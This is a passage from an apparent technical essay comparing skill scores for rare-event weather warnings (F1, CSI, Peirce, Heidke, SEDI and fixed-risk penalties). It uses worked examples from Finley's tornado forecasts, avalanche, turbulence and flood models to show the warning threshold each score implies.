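F1, the harmonic mean of precision and POD, equals 2 × hits / (warnings + events). An extra warning with probability *q* of being a hit adds 2*q* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 if 2*q* is greater than F1, so F1 reaches its maximum when the forecaster keeps adding warnings until *q* falls to half of F1. CSI equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the same threshold maximises both.

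With a best F1 of 0.4, for example, the threshold is 0.2. By the cost-loss rule, this suits a user for whom preventing one miss is worth five warnings. SALAMA, the thunderstorm network, had an F1 of about 0.40 at its published threshold, so a threshold near 0.2 would roughly maximise its CSI. Its Peirce score would be highest with a threshold at the base rate, 0.021, which suits a user for whom preventing one miss is worth about 48 warnings. Neither threshold is right for the two Qantas flights to Melbourne, which had thresholds of 0.008 and 0.117.

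The same reasoning gives the lowest probability at which one more warning would have improved each of Finley's scores:

| Score | Lowest useful probability | Warnings worth issuing to prevent one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 2 |
| Heidke, equitable threat score | 19% | 5.3 |
| CSI, F1 | 18.5% | 5.4 |
| SEDI | 5.3% | 19 |
| Peirce | 1.8% | 55 |

Much of the dispute over the right score is therefore about how many false alarms should count as much as one miss. Accuracy treats the two errors as equal, since the two warnings in its row are one hit and one false alarm. The figures for accuracy and the Peirce score would be the same for any forecaster of these tornadoes, while the other three depend on how good the forecasts already are.

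The choice of score can change a working forecast. Ebert and Milne discuss an avalanche method that finds the past days most similar to today and warns if at least *k* of them had avalanches. On Swiss data, the Peirce score was highest with *k* = 2 and the Heidke score with *k* = 3. On Scottish data, the best values were 3 for the Peirce score and 5 for the Heidke score. With the same data, a service that chose *k* using the Heidke score would issue fewer warnings and miss more avalanches than one that used the Peirce score.

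### The argument for SEDI

Ferro and Stephenson argue for SEDI mainly because it remains informative as events become rarer. In the Eskdalemuir table, SEDI is 0.77, 0.70 and 0.67 for the Met Office forecasts and 0.43, 0.37 and 0.36 for persistence. The difference between good and poor forecasts stays wide, while the Peirce scores of both approach zero. SEDI also does not depend on the base rate, and a forecaster cannot get a high score by always warning.

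This makes SEDI useful for comparing forecasts of moderate and extreme events. Magnusson, Haiden and Richardson (2014), in *Verification of extreme weather events*, used it to test forecasts from the European weather centre ECMWF. SEDI had improved more since 2002 for the most extreme 2% of values than for more ordinary weather, most clearly for temperature forecasts a week ahead. *Hapi* (2026), which introduces a learned flood model, uses F1 to compare models at one flood level and SEDI to compare results across levels. The model's SEDI at 72 hours was 0.931 for floods expected every 1.5 years and 0.724 for 100-year floods. SEDI does not have to fall as events become rarer, so the drop shows that the model was less skilful at forecasting rarer floods. *PARDIG* (2026) uses SEDI for the same reason in a test of satellite rainfall estimates, and also reports frequency bias (warnings divided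 by events).

The main objection to SEDI is that a classifier can score high on it and still give many false alarms. The clear-air turbulence classifier had a POD of 0.866 and a false positive rate of 0.150, which give a SEDI of 0.85, higher than Finley's 0.75. But at a base rate of 1%, about 94% of its warnings would be false, compared with 72% of Finley's.

Ferro and Stephenson would call this a misuse. They say researchers should first adjust the decision threshold until warnings are as frequent as events, as at Eskdalemuir, and report the original bias separately. The turbulence classifier would then issue about a sixteenth as many warnings, and its POD would drop. Finley's 0.75 is also unadjusted, since he gave almost twice as many warnings as there were tornadoes and left no probabilities for correcting this.

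Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that, after this adjustment, SEDI measures potential skill rather than the performance of the warnings people received, so they also report frequency bias and economic value. SEDI can also fail on small samples, because its formula is undefined if there are no misses or no false alarms. For events that occur once in several years, Magnusson and colleagues recommend examining each case individually.

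### The argument for the Peirce score

Ebert and Milne argue that the Peirce score is the only adequate skill score in the literature for rare and severe events. They require a score to correct for lucky hits and to measure forecasts against the weather, because a forecaster tries to match the weather and cannot change it. For severe events, they also require it to penalise a miss more than a false alarm.

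They illustrate the third requirement with two invented forecasters who have the same accuracy, 98.8%:

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct negatives | Heidke | Peirce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 500 | 0.619 | 0.823 |
| Forecaster B | 5 | 5 | 1 | 500 | 0.619 | 0.498 |

If the event is an avalanche, most people would prefer A, and only the Peirce score reflects that preference. The second requirement rules out precision, because its denominator is the number of warnings. It also rules out CSI and F1, which combine precision with POD.

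Several recent studies also use the Peirce score. *Improving prediction of heavy rainfall in the Mediterranean with Neural Networks* (2025) cites Ebert and Milne. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses the score as its main measure of yes-or-no forecasts because CSI and the Heidke score are hard to compare across events of different rarity.

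The Peirce score's weak point is that its penalty for a miss depends only on how rare the event is. Preventing one of Finley's misses was worth 55 warnings. If he had divided each of his districts into quarters and each tornado had stayed within one quarter, the figure would have been about 220, although the tornadoes would have been no more dangerous. In a 2004 presentation, *Verification of Rare Extreme Events*, Stephenson, Casati and Wilson made a related objection. They warned that forecasters can raise the Peirce score by warning too often, because the score is almost equal to POD for rare events.

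Ebert and Milne accept that the score encourages more warnings than the Heidke score does, and consider this an advantage when misses are serious. They also separate the quality of a forecast, meaning how well it matches the weather, from its value to a user. On this view, how many false alarms an airline can tolerate is a matter of value and should not affect a measure of skill.

That separation is reasonable for describing a finished set of forecasts, but it is hard to maintain once someone uses the score to set a threshold. Taggart and Loveday, of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, imagine the same shower system crossing nine places, with a 65% chance of rain at each. They judge the forecasts with SEEPS, an equitable score with three categories (dry, light and heavy) that weather centres commonly use for rainfall. Under this score, the best forecast is "heavy" in the dry climates and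 "dry" in the wettest ones.

The Peirce score has the same effect with two categories. Given a 10% chance of fog, a forecaster trying to maximize the score would warn at an airport where fog affects 1% of arrivals but not at one where it affects 15%. A crew for whom extra fuel is worthwhile when the chance of fog exceeds 5% should carry it to both airports.

Supporters of equitable scores also say that these scores discourage bias towards the more common outcome. Taggart and Loveday tested this with perfectly calibrated simulated forecasts and found that maximising an equitable score still produced a bias. With three equally common categories, forecasters who maximised the score chose the middle category too rarely, while those who forecast the average chose it too often.

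### The argument for ignoring correct negatives

Supporters of CSI and precision-recall curves do not want to give credit for easy decisions. *DPSformer* (2025), a study of heavy rain forecasts, notes that CSI is widely used for rare events because it ignores correct negatives. Imagine adding 10,000 calm winter cases to Finley's record, in all of which he rightly forecast no tornado:

| | Original record | With 10,000 easy cases |
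|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 99.3% |
| Peirce skill score | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| SEDI | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| CSI | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| FAR | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The extra non-events raise SEDI considerably, although Finley's tornado forecasts are no better. They can also raise the AUC. A turbulence developer could inflate these scores in the same way, even unintentionally, by including thousands of hours of data from air where nobody would expect turbulence. Scores that do not depend on the base rate are stable only if the extra non-events are as hard to judge as the original ones, and the ones added here are easier.

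CSI and precision also reflect users' experience of the warnings, because they leave out the thousands of hours with neither a warning nor an event. These correct negatives can be impossible to count. For example, pilots do not report smooth air, although this makes the count of false alarms unreliable too.

The usual objection to CSI is that it changes with the base rate and has no fixed value for random forecasts. Dangerous pixels were so common in the satellite images of storms that always warning scored almost as well as Munim's DART model. Ebert and Milne add that the number of correct negatives is usually known for rare and severe events, so there is seldom a reason to leave it out of the score.

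Supporters of CSI can answer the first objection by comparing scores only between forecasts for the same cases and reporting the base rate alongside them. *Hapi* similarly limits F1 comparisons to a single flood level. This works for choosing between two classifiers at one airport, but not for comparing results between airports or between moderate and severe turbulence.

Some researchers report several scores instead of choosing one. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026) proposes a scorecard with POD, FAR, CSI, the Peirce score and the Heidke score, which lets readers see whether a high POD comes from issuing too many warnings. But the developer must still pick one threshold before issuing any warnings, and the five scores may favour different thresholds.

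### Scoring probabilities and fixed-risk warnings

A fourth group would choose the threshold first and then use a score that matches it. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) introduced one called FIRM, short for "fixed risk multicategorical". In the simplest case, the forecaster should warn if the event's probability is above *t*. Each miss has a penalty of 1 − *t* and each false alarm a penalty of *t*, so following this rule gives the lowest expected penalty. With *t* = 5%, the penalty is 0.95 for a miss and 0.05 for a false alarm.

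Finley's 23 misses and 72 false alarms look good or bad depending on *t*:

| Threshold *t* | Finley's total penalty | Never warning | Always warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25.5 | 48.5 | 137.6 |
| 20% | 32.8 | 40.8 | 550.4 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 25.5 | 1,376 |

People who would take shelter at a 5% or 20% chance of a tornado were better off with his forecasts than with none, but those who would act only at a 50% chance would have done better to ignore them. *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024) judges a heatwave service in a similar way, by comparing it with never warning.

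*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) extends the method to graded warnings, where a service sets the warning level from both the severity of the weather and its probability. The score adds up penalties for each level of severity, so poor warnings of severe weather are harder to hide behind good warnings of moderate weather than they are with a pooled POD.

Every score of yes-or-no warnings implies a threshold, and it is better to choose *t* by weighing the harm from false alarms and missed events than to accept the one implied by the score's formula. It is fair to ask who should make that choice for a public weather service, because the harm differs greatly among its users. A total penalty at 5% is irrelevant to someone who acts at 50%. Such a service can publish the penalty at several thresholds or issue probabilities.

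Scoring the probabilities directly avoids choosing a single threshold, but the thresholds still have to be weighted. The Brier score is equivalent to averaging the fixed-risk penalty over every threshold *t* from 0 to 1, with equal weight. Nine-tenths of the weight therefore falls on thresholds above 10%, which few rare-event forecasts reach and many safety decisions don't use. This is one reason the Brier score separates forecasts of rare events so poorly.

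Taggart and Loveday showed that a score for probabilities can be equitable and still give forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. Earlier work had ruled this out for smooth scores, so theirs has a jump at the base rate, π. The penalty is π if the stated probability is above the base rate and the event does not occur, and 1 − π if the stated probability is at or below the base rate and the event occurs.

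This is the fixed-risk penalty with *t* set to the base rate, so it has the same limitation as the Peirce score. If fog occurs 1% of the time, forecasts of 2% and 90% receive identical scores. An airline that loads extra fuel when the chance of fog reaches 11.7% needs a score that distinguishes them. Averaging the fixed-risk penalty over the thresholds airlines use, perhaps from 0.5% to 15%, would do this.
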